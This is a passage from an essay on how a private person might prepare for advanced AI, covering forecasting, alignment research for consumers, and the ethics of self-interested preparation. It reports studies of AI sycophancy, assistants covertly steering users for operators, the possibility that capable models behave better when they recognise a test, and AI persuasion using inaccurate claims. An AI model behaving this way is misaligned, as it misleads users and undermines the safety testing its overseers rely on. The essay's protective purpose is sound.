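Ten years later, Jacob Falkovich argued in *Is Rationalist Self-Improvement Real?* (2019) that a correlation of 0.1 would be enormous. Using a survey of Alexander's blog readers, he added 25% to the incomes of those who had come from LessWrong, about a quarter of the total. The correlation between coming from LessWrong and income rose only from −0.01 to 0.02, and he would have had to triple their incomes to reach 0.1. So rationality could make people noticeably richer without the effect being visible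 in a chart.

He is right that the survey couldn't have detected a 25% gain, but that isn't evidence that there was one. The correlation it found was slightly negative.

Falkovich suggested that rationality improves a person by perhaps 3% a year, which compounds to 27% after eight years and to roughly three times the starting level between college and the age of 55. Nobody has measured the 3%, and the total assumes that each year's gain builds on the last. In the Good Judgment Project, another year of forecasting gave returning volunteers no significant advantage over newcomers, which is a small piece of evidence against that assumption.

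The two men even drew opposite conclusions from the same figures. LessWrong had discussed Bitcoin in 2011, when one coin cost 91 cents. Of Alexander's readers who had come from the forum, 15% later made more than $1,000 from cryptocurrency and 3% made more than $100,000. Alexander gave the community a C because so few had acted on an opportunity that had been presented to them. Falkovich gave it an A because many members had been too young, too poor or too late to invest, and the rest had still done far better than the public. Neither could say how many members lost money because the same habits of thought led them to other unusual investments.

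Falkovich admitted that LessWrong readers are an unusual group and that the techniques might not work for most people. He also credited rationality with large improvements in his own finances, friendships and love life. Alexander answered that someone so clever and motivated would have done equally well with any other philosophy of self-improvement. Only an experiment that randomly assigned people like Falkovich to different philosophies could settle the question.

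In a later exchange, Alexander accepted that rationality could be very useful for questions unlike those human brains evolved to handle. He doubted it could help much with money or romance, because people have wanted those for thousands of years and have presumably found most of the tricks. Falkovich replied that the world is getting stranger, which makes traditional advice less reliable. Ruth can take some encouragement from both, since whether to get an implant that changes what she enjoys is among the least familiar choices a person could face.

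### Choices that nobody scores

But unfamiliar choices are also the hardest to train for. Morewedge and colleagues reviewed earlier research on whether skills carry over from one kind of problem to another, and many of the examples are discouraging. Weather forecasters are well calibrated about rain but overconfident about general knowledge. Like other academics, philosophers trained in logic change their minds about a moral dilemma when it is presented differently. Doctors, as much as patients, are more likely to prefer a treatment when they hear how many people survive it than when they hear how many die, even though the numbers mean the same thing. Ruth will probably hear about the life-extending treatment in whichever form makes it more attractive.

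Whether people become expert seems to depend on how clear the feedback is, how often the event occurs and how many things influence it. A weather forecaster finds out every day whether it rained. If Ruth accepts the treatment, she may wait decades for the result, and she will never find out how her life would have gone without it.

She will also have too few cases to learn from. Suppose Ruth is perfectly calibrated and gives ten events a 70% chance each. About 15% of the time, five or fewer will happen, and she will look overconfident because of bad luck. With a hundred such events, the chance that fifty or fewer happen is tiny. She can easily make a hundred forecasts about the news in a year, but she won't make even ten decisions about altering her mind.

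Base rates also become harder to use, because she has to choose what to compare the treatment with. If makers had withdrawn 5% of new drugs and 30% of new implants for safety reasons (both figures are invented), she would get very different answers depending on whether she thought the treatment was more like a drug or an implant.

Some of what Ruth practises should still carry over, because a large decision usually contains smaller questions whose answers can be checked. Before accepting the device, she could forecast whether its maker will still be trading in five years, whether a regulator will restrict it within two, and how many early users will ask for its removal. If she can wait, she will learn some of the answers before she has to decide. She could also practise on old cases. In *The Craft And The Codex*, Alexander recommends looking at many complicated disputes and checking back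 once they are resolved, to get better at judging when to trust the experts. Ruth might read what doctors and manufacturers claimed about a dozen treatments when they were new, decide which claims she would have believed, and then look up what happened.

The Paris experiment suggests how much training might help with a question of this sort. Trained students picked the better option 41.2% of the time and untrained students 27.8%, a difference of about 13 percentage points. That is close to the ten-point improvements in the invented examples about choosing a life and choosing an adviser. But the racing case had a correct answer that students could find in the documents, which makes it much more like checking whether an adviser has left something out than like deciding whether one would enjoy being 150.

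### When an AI forecasts better

By 2026, Ruth also has to consider whether it's worth being good at forecasting herself. The forecasting website Metaculus runs seasonal tournaments called Metaculus Cups, in which people and AI systems can answer the same questions, and an AI has now won one. A single win is limited evidence, because tournament winners are usually lucky as well as good, and it doesn't show that AI would beat a team of the best human forecasters over several seasons. But Ruth is an accountant who practises twice a week, not one of the best forecasters, so an AI's forecasts only have to be better than hers to be more useful to her.

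If it does, she gains little by improving her Brier score from 0.21 to 0.19. If an AI averages 0.15 on the same questions, she would do better to copy its forecasts without any training than to complete the course and rely on her own. She could still contribute when she knew something the AI didn't, such as that her manager had started asking for copies of everyone's procedures. But she would lose the benefit of the AI's forecasts if she overruled them at the wrong times, as she would with any good adviser.

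Learning to score forecasts stays useful for longer than learning to make them. Ruth could use a spreadsheet to record what two AI advisers predict over the next year about her heating bills, her employer's plans and whether a new medicine will help her back. She could then calculate which adviser was more accurate and whether either was overconfident. Scoring takes an hour to learn and a few minutes a week, and it lets her judge the advisers without relying on their makers' advertising.

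Even so, Ruth couldn't assume that an adviser with a good record on heating bills would be as reliable about the treatment. Its skill, like hers, might not transfer from one subject to another, and its maker might profit from only one of the answers. Tournament questions also need a definite result that organisers can check, usually fairly soon, so a Metaculus Cup couldn't include "Will I be glad I did this?" Ruth would still have to decide which questions to ask.

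She could therefore keep the hour of training, the habit of looking for base rates and a running score of her advisers, and give up most of the forecasting. That would free nearly two evenings a week. She might spend one learning enough medicine to understand the treatment, and the other with friends who could tell her if the device had changed her.

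## What knowing about alignment gives a private person

On her third evening, Ruth reads alignment papers. Much of what she reads is about building safer AI systems, which she will never do. But some of it explains why an assistant can give bad advice even when it has the information to give good advice, and this could affect which assistant she trusts with her money or health.

### Why assistants flatter

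A chatbot starts out as a program that predicts the next word of a text. *Ask ChatGPT* (Wang and Kantarcioglu, 2025), a review of the risks to ordinary users, traces flattery to a later stage of training. People say which answers they prefer, and developers train a second program, the preference model, to predict those choices, then train the chatbot to produce answers that the preference model scores highly. This improves the chatbot as long as people prefer answers that are true and useful. But people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them to one that is correct, so the preference model learns to sometimes give the agreeable answer a higher score.

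Even a slight preference for agreeable answers can have a large effect. Suppose people choose the agreeable answer 55 times out of 100. The preference model would score agreement a little higher than correctness, and a chatbot trained to get the highest score might agree almost every time.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested 11 AI models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers had voted that all of these posters were in the wrong, but the models told them they weren't at fault in 51% of cases on average.

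In one of the team's experiments, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot, which flattered some and not others. On a seven-point scale of how right they thought they were, the people it flattered rated themselves about one point higher. They were also 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, rated the chatbot's answers 9% higher and trusted it more. These effects hardly changed when the researchers accounted for personality, demographics and attitudes to AI, so Ruth shouldn't assume she is too sensible to be swayed by flattery.

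If she wants to leave the housing association, she could ask an assistant for advice in two separate conversations, once as someone keen to leave and once as someone keen to stay. If it agrees with her both times, she shouldn't resign on its advice. Asking "Are you sure?" is a poor check, because chatbots often wrongly admit to mistakes when challenged. After a quarrel with her sister, she could ask how her sister would tell the story, since the flattering chatbot tended to leave out the other person's point of view. Cheng and colleagues didn't test whether questions like these help, but each takes only a minute.

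### Whose instructions they follow

AI developers, the companies that use their systems and the people who talk to those systems can want different things. A company that offers an assistant on its website usually gives it instructions that customers can't see. The assistant may follow those instructions perfectly and still advise a customer badly.

For a persuasion experiment in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) built a booking assistant that helped people choose among five New York hotels and gave priority to certain "Featured" ones. An assistant like this can influence people without lying, through what it shows them first. With different instructions, the same AI model could have compared the hotels neutrally.

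Ruth might therefore use her pension provider's assistant to find out what the provider charges, but not to decide whether to move her pension elsewhere. For that, she would want an adviser whose maker earns the same whatever she chooses.

### Why good behaviour in tests may not carry over

Even a clean record in a developer's tests is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. If an assistant gives no dangerous advice in 1,000 test conversations, its true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 3 in 1,000, or 3,000 failures in a million conversations. That calculation assumes that real conversations resemble the tests, but a capable system might recognise a test and behave better during it.

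Tests can also exaggerate a danger. In one OpenAI test, an AI tries to persuade another AI to give it money, and GPT-4o succeeded up to 57% of the time. When Fan and colleagues had GPT-4o try this on people, 32.4% of those without special training agreed to pay, although they knew the payments were simulated.

This could change how Ruth lets an AI assistant handle her bills. Even if it did well in its developer's tests, she could start by giving it access to an account holding £50, and raise the amount after it had paid the right people for several months.

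### Reading a safety report

Developers often publish a report on their safety tests when they release a model. Ruth reads accounts for a living, and she would want to know some of the same things about these reports, such as who did the checking, what they left out and what each percentage is a percentage of.

Ruth could practise on a claim that Margondai and colleagues discuss. Researchers with ties to Microsoft reported that the company's AI system correctly diagnosed at least 80% of 304 cases from a medical journal, while 21 doctors averaged 20%. The journal had picked unusually difficult cases, and the doctors were generalists who weren't allowed to look anything up or consult a colleague. The system may well be excellent at difficult diagnoses, but the comparison isn't much help in deciding whether to ask an AI or her GP about a sore back.

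Percentages also need translating into everyday terms. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) raises the question of what a score of 85% on MMLU, a widely used exam for AI models, would mean to an everyday user. Ruth could convert such figures into mistakes per year. If an assistant were wrong about drug interactions 2% of the time and she asked it a question every week, she would get about one wrong answer a year. She might accept that if a pharmacist also checked her prescriptions, but not if nobody did.

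She should also check whether the developer tested the version she uses, and whether the tests measured flattery. Much of a typical safety report covers dangers to the public, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, so a reassuring report may contain almost nothing about advice on pensions. She could probably learn to read safety reports this way in a few evenings.

### Whether people can tell good advice from bad

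Knowing that an assistant can be wrong helps Ruth only if she can tell when it is. The largest summary of the older evidence is a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which combined 106 experiments. According to Margondai and colleagues, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination did 0.46 better than the person alone when the person was better than the AI, but 0.54 worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

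Most of those experiments used simple systems that predate modern chatbots, and their results varied widely. But trials with newer systems have also found that people often fail to improve on the AI. In a 2024 trial, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored a median of 76% on diagnostic reasoning, doctors without it scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved doctors' diagnoses, whether it gave the first opinion or the second, but the doctors and AI together did not clearly beat the AI alone.

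Bad advice can also make people's decisions worse than no advice would. When radiologists saw a wrong reading of a mammogram that they believed came from an AI, their accuracy fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45%. More experienced radiologists did better, but the wrong readings still affected them. Knowing the subject also gave limited protection in *AI Knows Best?* (2025), which compared tutors with members of the public on decisions about tutoring. On questions where the AI suggested a wrong answer without explaining it, the tutors were wrong 66% of the time and the public about 76%.

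A citation can make wrong advice harder to resist. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 doctors answered 70.8% of questions correctly alone and 82.6% with an AI's help. Doctors who had been wrong accepted the AI's correct answer 34% of the time without a supporting citation and 77% of the time with one. But when the AI was wrong and the doctor had been right, the share who kept their own answer fell from 92% without a citation to 35% with one.

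Suppose Ruth reacted to citations in the same way, and disagreed with her adviser 100 times, with one of them right each time.

| Times the adviser is right | Ruth's correct final answers without supporting citations | Ruth's correct final answers with them |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 69 | 52 |
| 57 | 59 | 59 |
| 80 | 46 | 69 |

Citations would help Ruth only if the adviser was right in more than 57% of their disagreements. The table probably overstates the effect of a citation by itself, because the doctors judged whether each source supported the answer, and doctors already convinced by the answer may have been more likely to say it did. Still, before changing her mind about a medicine, she should open the source and check that it contains what the assistant claims.

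Governments often rely on people to catch a machine's mistakes. In 2022, Ben Green reviewed 41 policies requiring human oversight of algorithms and concluded that people largely can't provide the oversight these policies require. Such policies can make flawed systems seem legitimate and create a false sense of security. Ruth could develop the same false sense of security if a year of reading alignment papers convinced her that she could supervise an adviser whose mistakes she still wouldn't notice.

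Margondai and colleagues suggest that organisations plant known errors and measure how many their reviewers catch. Ruth could adapt this to test herself by asking a friend to change five figures in an AI's summary of her pension options. If she found only two, she would know not to rely on her own reading when she chose a pension, and could pay a human adviser to check the summary.

### How persuasive AI has become

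An assistant whose goal is to get her to say yes may also be better at arguing than anyone she has met. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI, typically for 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell participants whether their partner was a human or an AI. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

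| Persuaders | Preparation | Average shift compared with a neutral chat, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | None | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | About 3 hours of live practice | 7.2 |
| 56 elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours, using a tool that showed what the AI would have said | 9.7 |
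| AI models | An instruction to persuade by giving information | About 13 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the issues themselves and could win up to £1,000, but none reliably beat the AI. In a fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, AI increased the average donation by 21 pence, while canvassers whose firm had raised money for the charity for seven years increased it by 7 pence.

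The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. It averaged 294 words a message and answered in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Conversations with more factual claims changed more minds. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and people could hardly tell when their partner was making things up.

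For Ruth, this suggests asking for one reason at a time and checking it before hearing the next. That wouldn't make her safe, since the slower AI was still as persuasive as a coached champion. Waiting might help her more. When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. If an assistant talks her into wanting the mood-altering device, she may want it much less by the summer, as long as she hasn't had it fitted and doesn't keep discussing it with the assistant.

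These were conversations between strangers about politics and small donations. People might be more careful about getting an implant than about donating £1, but they might be easier to persuade if the assistant has helped them for years.

### Whether knowing about AI protects anyone

A warning can help people resist AI persuasion for a short time. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) had 3,208 Americans discuss political topics with an AI that was trying to change their views. Just before the conversation, some read a few sentences explaining that an AI can be instructed to persuade and may present information selectively. The warning reduced the change in their views by about 48%, or roughly two points on a 100-point scale. It made no detectable difference if people were also told which side the AI would argue.

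The result is encouraging, although it comes from a preprint. But it gives Ruth little reason to study for a year, since everyone who read the warning learned its contents in under a minute. She needs to remember the warning at the right time, and a note stuck to her screen could remind her.

The tutorial in *Train Yourself as an LLM* is closer to what Ruth reads on her third evening. People spend about 15 minutes playing the part of a language model in training. They predict words, imitate sample answers and then choose the answers that would earn the highest reward. Fan and colleagues randomly assigned 274 people to the tutorial or to a video about the history of AI. Each person then met an AI that asked for a charitable donation, tried to get money for no good reason or recommended a hotel. The tutorial reduced the odds that the AI persuaded someone by 42%, so if half of the video group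 gave in, about 37% of the tutorial group would.

The estimate is uncertain enough that the true effect could be very small. The tutorial also included examples of manipulation, so it may have worked mainly as a warning. People who took it rated their own knowledge of AI higher, but those with higher ratings were no harder to persuade. Fan and colleagues didn't test them again, so nobody knows how long the effect lasted.

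Both experiments measured whether people resisted persuasion, which isn't the same as telling good advice from bad. In the tutorial experiment, fewer people gave in to the con artist, but fewer gave in to the charity too. If Ruth became equally suspicious of every assistant, she would turn down good advice about the life-extending treatment as well as bad.

The evidence on over-reliance is less encouraging. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial with 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which covered large language models, according to the preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The doctors worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT if they wished. The researchers gave a randomly chosen group suggestions containing deliberate, serious errors, and that group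 did significantly worse. The trial had no untrained doctors for comparison, so the course may have helped, but it didn't make the doctors immune.

None of these studies shows that lasting knowledge of alignment protects people from relying on bad advice. The only protection they show against persuasion is in a conversation soon after a warning or a short lesson.

*From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) argues that facts about AI aren't enough and that people need to experience its failures. The idea comes from research on persuasion, where exposure to weak versions of an argument can make people more resistant to stronger ones, much as a vaccine does. This is still a theory about AI literacy, but Ruth could easily try it by spending an evening asking an assistant about housing association accounts, a subject in which she can recognise a wrong answer. She could note whether it makes mistakes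 and how confident it sounds when it does.

Knowing a subject may also help a person resist persuasion a little. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among people who knew more about an issue and 7.0 among those who knew less. This is another small reason for her to spend an evening studying medicine.

### Hearing news early

Another argument for following alignment research is that people close to the field see changes coming and can act before everyone else. Some LessWrong readers got rich because the site discussed Bitcoin early. Todd scored recent forecasts and found that AI experts underestimated progress less than superforecasters did. Margondai and colleagues point out that AI can usually do a task some time before this affects jobs, and that retraining is cheap during that gap.

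But Ruth wouldn't be an insider. Employees of AI companies can see unreleased models, while she would read the same public reports as any journalist. She might understand them sooner, but she would still have to guess when the advances they described would affect her. Margondai and colleagues cite a study of 25,000 Danish workers in occupations exposed to chatbots, which found no significant effect on their earnings or hours two years after the technology began to spread. Someone who had recognized how capable chatbots were and changed careers at once could have given up a good job years too early.

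A small community can also make a forecast look better supported than it is, as Arnold thought might have happened with his in 2018. If twenty people on a forum expect accountants to lose their jobs by 2028, but all got the date from the same two forecasters, Ruth has heard at most two independent opinions.

This could cost her money. Suppose that retraining early would leave her £10,000 better off if her job disappeared and £4,000 worse off if it didn't. She should retrain if the chance of losing her job is above about 29%. If the true chance is 15% but the forum convinces her it is 50%, she will retrain expecting to gain £3,000 on average, when she should expect to lose £1,900.

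She can reduce this risk without leaving the forum. When she reads a striking prediction, she can trace it to the person who first made it and look for a well-informed person who disagrees. She can also record which predictions she heard early, whether they came true, and whether knowing sooner would have changed anything she did. She might get a better warning about her own job from people who sell accounting software to housing associations, because they know which tasks their customers have stopped giving to staff.

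## Whether such preparation is selfish

Ruth studies mainly for her own benefit, although she believes AI might kill everybody. A friend who calls this selfish could mean that her motive is poor, that she gains at other people's expense, or that hoping for a longer life will lead her to support the wrong AI policy. Any one of these could be true without the others.

### Her motive

People usually think it is sensible to look after themselves. Ruth pays into a pension and has her eyes tested, and her friends would worry if she stopped. Nobody is worse off because she does these things, and if she didn't, her sister might one day have to support her. Learning to recognise bad medical advice seems no different.

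*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), applies this ordinary prudence to AI. Bostrom compares building superintelligence to having risky heart surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal. A patient weighs the chance of dying in surgery against the years she might gain, and few people would think worse of her for it. Bostrom asks when superintelligence should arrive if only the interests of people alive today count, and finds that the answer depends on a person's age, health and wealth. But he doesn't argue that people should care only about themselves, and he leaves future generations for later work.

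Impartial ethics, which gives everyone's interests equal weight, can demand far more, and Bostrom has also made one of its most demanding claims. In a 2013 paper, which Haggstrom quotes in *Full speed ahead!*, he estimated that cutting existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point is worth at least 100 million human lives. That reduction is one chance in 100 million, so the estimate is right only if the future could hold at least 10¹⁶ lives.

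By that standard, Ruth can hardly justify an evening of forecasting or an evening at the cinema. Someone who objects to her studying in particular needs a narrower complaint, perhaps that she has noticed a danger and is thinking only of herself. A hotel guest who smells smoke and quietly packs her suitcase has behaved badly, because she could have warned the other guests. How far this applies to Ruth depends on how much she could do for anyone else.

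### Why self-interest rarely leads to safety work

Safety is a public good, which means everyone benefits from it whether or not they helped provide it. Suppose Ruth could leave accountancy for a career that would cut the chance of a fatal catastrophe by one in a million. If she has fifty years left to live, this would give her about 26 more minutes of life on average. Across eight billion people, the same career would save 8,000 lives on average.

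Suppose that private preparation would improve her own prospects by 1%, which is like gaining another six months of life. It would then be worth 10,000 times as much to her as the career. Expecting to live much longer wouldn't change this ratio, since both benefits are fractions of her lifespan. The 1% is invented and may well be too high, since there is little evidence that study improves large decisions. But even a 0.01% improvement would be worth 100 times as much to her as the career.

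Even if Ruth cared about ten friends and relatives as much as herself, the safety career would still be worth about 900 times less to her than a 1% improvement in her own prospects. But there are so many strangers that she would only have to value each one's life at one 800,000th of her own for the two choices to be equally good. On these numbers, a person needs very little altruism to prefer the safety career, though self-interest alone would never lead her to it.

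A selfish person could still vote for a tax to fund safety research. Suppose a tax of £10 on everyone alive raised £80 billion for research that lowered the risk by one percentage point. Ruth would gain six months of life on average, which is well worth £10 to her. If she gave the £10 voluntarily and nobody else did, she would gain about two thousandths of a second.

Arnold's comment that the selfish and altruistic plans are often the same seems to contradict this. He was thinking partly of worlds in which AI quickly goes far beyond human ability. If savings and judgement would both be useless there, he is right that even 26 minutes is better than nothing. But Ruth could spend the time with her friends instead. If the career deprived her of more than 26 minutes' worth of enjoyment, a purely selfish Ruth should turn it down.

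Arnold's claim is stronger for someone with much more influence. If the head of an AI company could lower the risk by a percentage point, they would personally gain as much as Ruth hopes to gain from preparing. The claim also holds for someone who would enjoy safety research as much as any other job and earn as much from it, because they would get the 26 minutes without giving anything up.

In *My Most Likely Reason to Die Young is AI X-Risk*, AISafetyIsNotLongtermist (2022), a pseudonymous 23-year-old man in Britain, tried to make the danger feel personal. He put his chance of dying within thirty years at 3.7% from AI and 5.3% from natural causes, so AI made up 41% of his risk of dying young. The 3.7% is shaky, partly because he took it from an estimate of existential catastrophe, which can include humanity losing control of its future without everyone dying.

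He argued that AI risk threatens people alive now, so someone can care about it without caring about the distant future, and he found this motivating. But he thought self-interest probably couldn't justify working on AI safety, because one person's effect is tiny, as it is with climate change.

Some readers doubted that fear for one's own life is a good motive, even for useful work. One commenter worried that dwelling on it would make people less playful and imaginative, and lead them to worse career and research decisions. The commenter suggested that a general who obsesses over his own death will probably make more mistakes. Another reader said the post had made the danger feel real for the first time. Both effects are plausible, but nobody in the discussion had measured either. Since frightened people are easier to sell things to, Ruth might watch for the first effect in her own study.

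### Whether anyone else loses

Some advantages are worth having only because other people lack them. If a trial of the life-extending treatment has 1,000 places and Ruth gets one because she heard about it early, somebody else misses out. If she buys shares before the seller hears news that will raise their price, much of her profit is money the seller would have made. The same is true of anyone who saves to own a larger share of the economy after AGI than other people.

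Understanding is usually different, because Ruth can share it without losing it. If she discovers that an adviser recommends the mood-altering device too often, she can tell her sister. She can also post her scores for several advisers online for anyone to use.

Even people who never read her scores might benefit. Suppose an honest adviser would lead 30% of customers to buy the device and a biased one would lead 60% to, but customers who check advisers refuse to buy anything from a company with a biased one. Once more than half of customers check, the company sells more with an honest adviser, so customers who don't check get honest advice too. Checking is therefore also partly a public good, and self-interested people will probably do too little of it. On this view, Ruth's friend should want more people to study the way Ruth does.

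Someone who prepares this way can still use what she learns to gain status over other people. If she studies persuasion to resist salesmen, she also learns how to sell. If she follows AI news mainly to get into queues before other people, she is using what she knows to take places from them. To tell whether she is after an advantage over others, she can ask herself if she would mind everyone else learning the same things.

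### Rushkoff's criticism of escape plans

The best-known attack on private preparation targets people far richer than Ruth. In *Survival of the Richest*, Douglas Rushkoff (2018) describes a meeting at a private resort where he expected to give a speech on the future of technology. Instead, five very wealthy men, most or all of them from hedge funds, asked him questions, first about cryptocurrency and later about whether New Zealand or Alaska would suffer less from climate change.

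Rushkoff describes a meeting with a group of men, one of whom, the head of a brokerage house, had nearly finished building an underground bunker. He asked, "How do I maintain authority over my security force after the event?" "The event" was the group's term for whatever brought society down, such as environmental collapse, a virus or a nuclear explosion. The men spent the rest of the hour on this problem. They considered locking up the food with combinations only they knew, making the guards wear disciplinary collars, and building robots to replace the guards. Rushkoff concluded that for these men the future of technology was about escape.

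Rushkoff later expanded the essay into a book. According to Publishers Weekly's review, *Survival of the Richest*, he says the very rich believe that enough wealth will let them "insulate themselves from the damage they are creating". Besides selfishness, he accuses them of helping to cause a disaster that they have some power to prevent.

The accusation has since spread to the people building AI. Harrison Dupré (2025), in *Numerous Billionaires Preparing for End of Society*, repeats a report that Ilya Sutskever, then at OpenAI, told colleagues they would definitely build a bunker before releasing AGI. Sam Altman, who runs the company, told a magazine in 2016 that he had guns, gold, antibiotics and land in California he could fly to. Abgottspon (2026) reports, in *I miliardari della tecnologia costruiscono bunker, per paura delle loro stesse creazioni*, that Rushkoff has more recently described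 a social media founder who was deleting his traces from the internet in case a future AI took them as hostile. Rushkoff asked whether people with such dark expectations should lead society.

Much of this evidence is anecdotal, and some of the anecdotes are about people Rushkoff doesn't name. But his question is a good one for anyone who is both increasing a risk and preparing to escape it, because someone who expects to survive a disaster has less reason to prevent it.

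Ruth isn't in that position, because she isn't building AI and couldn't stop those who are. A bunker is useful to its owner only if he can keep other people out, but Ruth can use her knowledge of base rates without excluding anyone, and she could teach everyone on her street how to score an AI adviser. Rushkoff's criticism would apply more directly if she took a well-paid job speeding up AI and spent the salary on land in New Zealand.

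The charge of selfishness does partly fit Ruth. Once she can recognise a biased adviser, she has less reason to campaign for a law against them, even though the law would probably protect her better than study. Her sister, who doesn't study, would still need the law. If a few thousand of the most careful customers learned to protect themselves and then lost interest, everyone else would lose some of the people best able to explain the problem to a regulator. Ruth can avoid this with little effort by sending the regulator what she finds.

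### Who should want AI sooner

The conflict with other people's interests is sharper when it comes to how fast AI should develop. Bostrom's simplest model shows why. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligent medicine could give everyone the yearly death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which works out at about 1,400 years. If building superintelligence at once would kill everybody with probability *x*, it raises average life expectancy when

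(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever *x* is below about 97%.

That calculation allows only a choice between now and never. Bostrom then lets people wait while safety research lowers the risk. Let *p* be the risk today, *r* the rate at which research reduces it, *m*₀ a person's yearly rate of dying now and *m*₁ the much lower rate after a successful launch. The wait that maximises life expectancy is

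*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)].

At that point, the safety a person gains from a little more delay balances the extra chance of dying before the launch. If the risk is 50% today and falls by a tenth each year, the formula gives very different dates for different life expectancies.

| Person | Years left without AGI | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth's elderly neighbour | 12 | 1.3 years | 44% |
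| Average person alive today | 40 | 9.4 years | 19% |
| Ruth | 50 | 11.2 years | 15% |

In the model, a person's chance of dying is the same every year, but a 34-year-old is much less likely to die in the next decade than in later ones. Ruth could therefore wait longer than the table suggests. Her future grandchildren would want an even longer wait, since they would bear the risk of extinction but gain nothing from saving people who would otherwise die before they were born. Getting the risk down to 1% would take 37 years, by which time the neighbour would almost certainly be dead.

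Bostrom's fuller models usually give short waits too, though the best wait is somewhat longer for people who value each extra century less than the last. He suggests moving quickly to AGI and perhaps pausing briefly before using it widely, but says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. He also notes that an old person with a beloved grandchild may prefer to wait.

Ruth might be tempted to favour haste mainly because she is interested in the life-extending treatment. Bostrom cites a 2024 model by the economist Charles Jones, in which people can tolerate a much greater total risk if AI also reduces ordinary deaths. If AI offered Ruth only more money, she would have less reason to gamble, because a second fortune would add little to her life.

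Selfish gambles matter most when powerful people make them. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, finds that it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few per cent from deploying AGI, but that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept a higher risk. Spreading safety techniques may therefore not always reduce the danger. For example, an ageing company owner who would accept a 6% risk waits while the risk is 10%. If a new technique lowers it to 5%, he launches, though everyone else would have preferred him to wait until it was 2%.

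### The case for counting people alive now

On the Effective Altruism Forum, one critic of AI pauses thinks it is right to give present people's gains a lot of weight. If every possible future person counts as much as a living one, and there could be more than 10²³ of them, everyone alive today counts for almost nothing, which the critic finds appalling. Someone who cared above all about preserving the species might delay a cure for ageing by a century to make extinction one percentage point less likely, although billions of people would die in the meantime. The critic points out that people already risk death for much smaller benefits when they drive, despite a lifetime chance of more than 1% that a car will kill them.

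This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks that giving any weight to one's own life is selfish. Ruth and her neighbour are as real as anyone else, and a policy that lets them die needs a good reason. But the critic admits that the argument for speed depends largely on the risk being low, and accepts that a brief pause could be worthwhile if it made AI much safer. Others answered that rushing also threatens people alive now, through unemployment, concentrated power and extinction. A person could therefore ignore future generations and still want AI to slow down.

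Haggstrom objects to Bostrom's paper on different grounds. He thinks most people would refuse even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000, and that nobody should launch superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. The issue of consent also weakens the comparison with driving, since drivers mostly choose the risk themselves. Haggstrom is 58, so he would have less time to wait than Ruth, yet he finds the case for speed abhorrent. His example shows that a personal stake needn't decide a person's politics, though one example can't show how common this is.

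Another pseudonymous forum writer, an American born in 2001, modelled the selfish case for speeding up AGI. In the model, the writer had a 10% chance of dying before AGI, a 35% chance of dying from it, a 43% chance of living to see a cure for ageing, and a 12% chance of surviving AGI but dying anyway. The writer expected some readers to conclude that they should hurry AGI along so as not to miss the cure, but thought safety work and healthy living would be much better choices, even for the vast majority of purely selfish people. Someone in their twenties or thirties probably won't die before AGI, and is much more likely to die from it.

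The model depends on a guess that a successful AGI would cure ageing within about five years on average. A commenter called this guess extremely wild, because testing whether a treatment slows ageing requires waiting for people to age. If the cure took forty years, there would be less to gain from hurrying.

By the writer's own figures, one person's safety work might lower the chance of dying from AGI by a few millionths, while healthy living might raise the chance of surviving until AGI by about a percentage point, thousands of times as much. So the reply gives Ruth a good selfish reason not to want AI rushed, but not one to change careers. Acceleration has the same weakness as safety work, because one accountant can't noticeably hurry AGI either.

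None of this shows that people who prepare privately favour faster AI. Bostrom's model describes what would be in their interest, and he notes that what people say they want may differ from it. Ruth could still check herself for motivated reasoning. Before a vote on slowing AI down, she could write down how she would vote if the treatment could never work for anyone over thirty. If that differed from how she planned to vote, she would know that her hope of a longer life was influencing her opinion. One vote has almost no effect on when the treatment arrives, so she would give up very little by voting for what she thought best for everyone.

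## Whether it takes time from safety work

Ruth's friend could stop calling her selfish and still think she should spend her evenings on something more valuable. If AI might kill everybody and Ruth could help prevent it, she could give the 300 hours a year she spends on private study to direct safety work instead.

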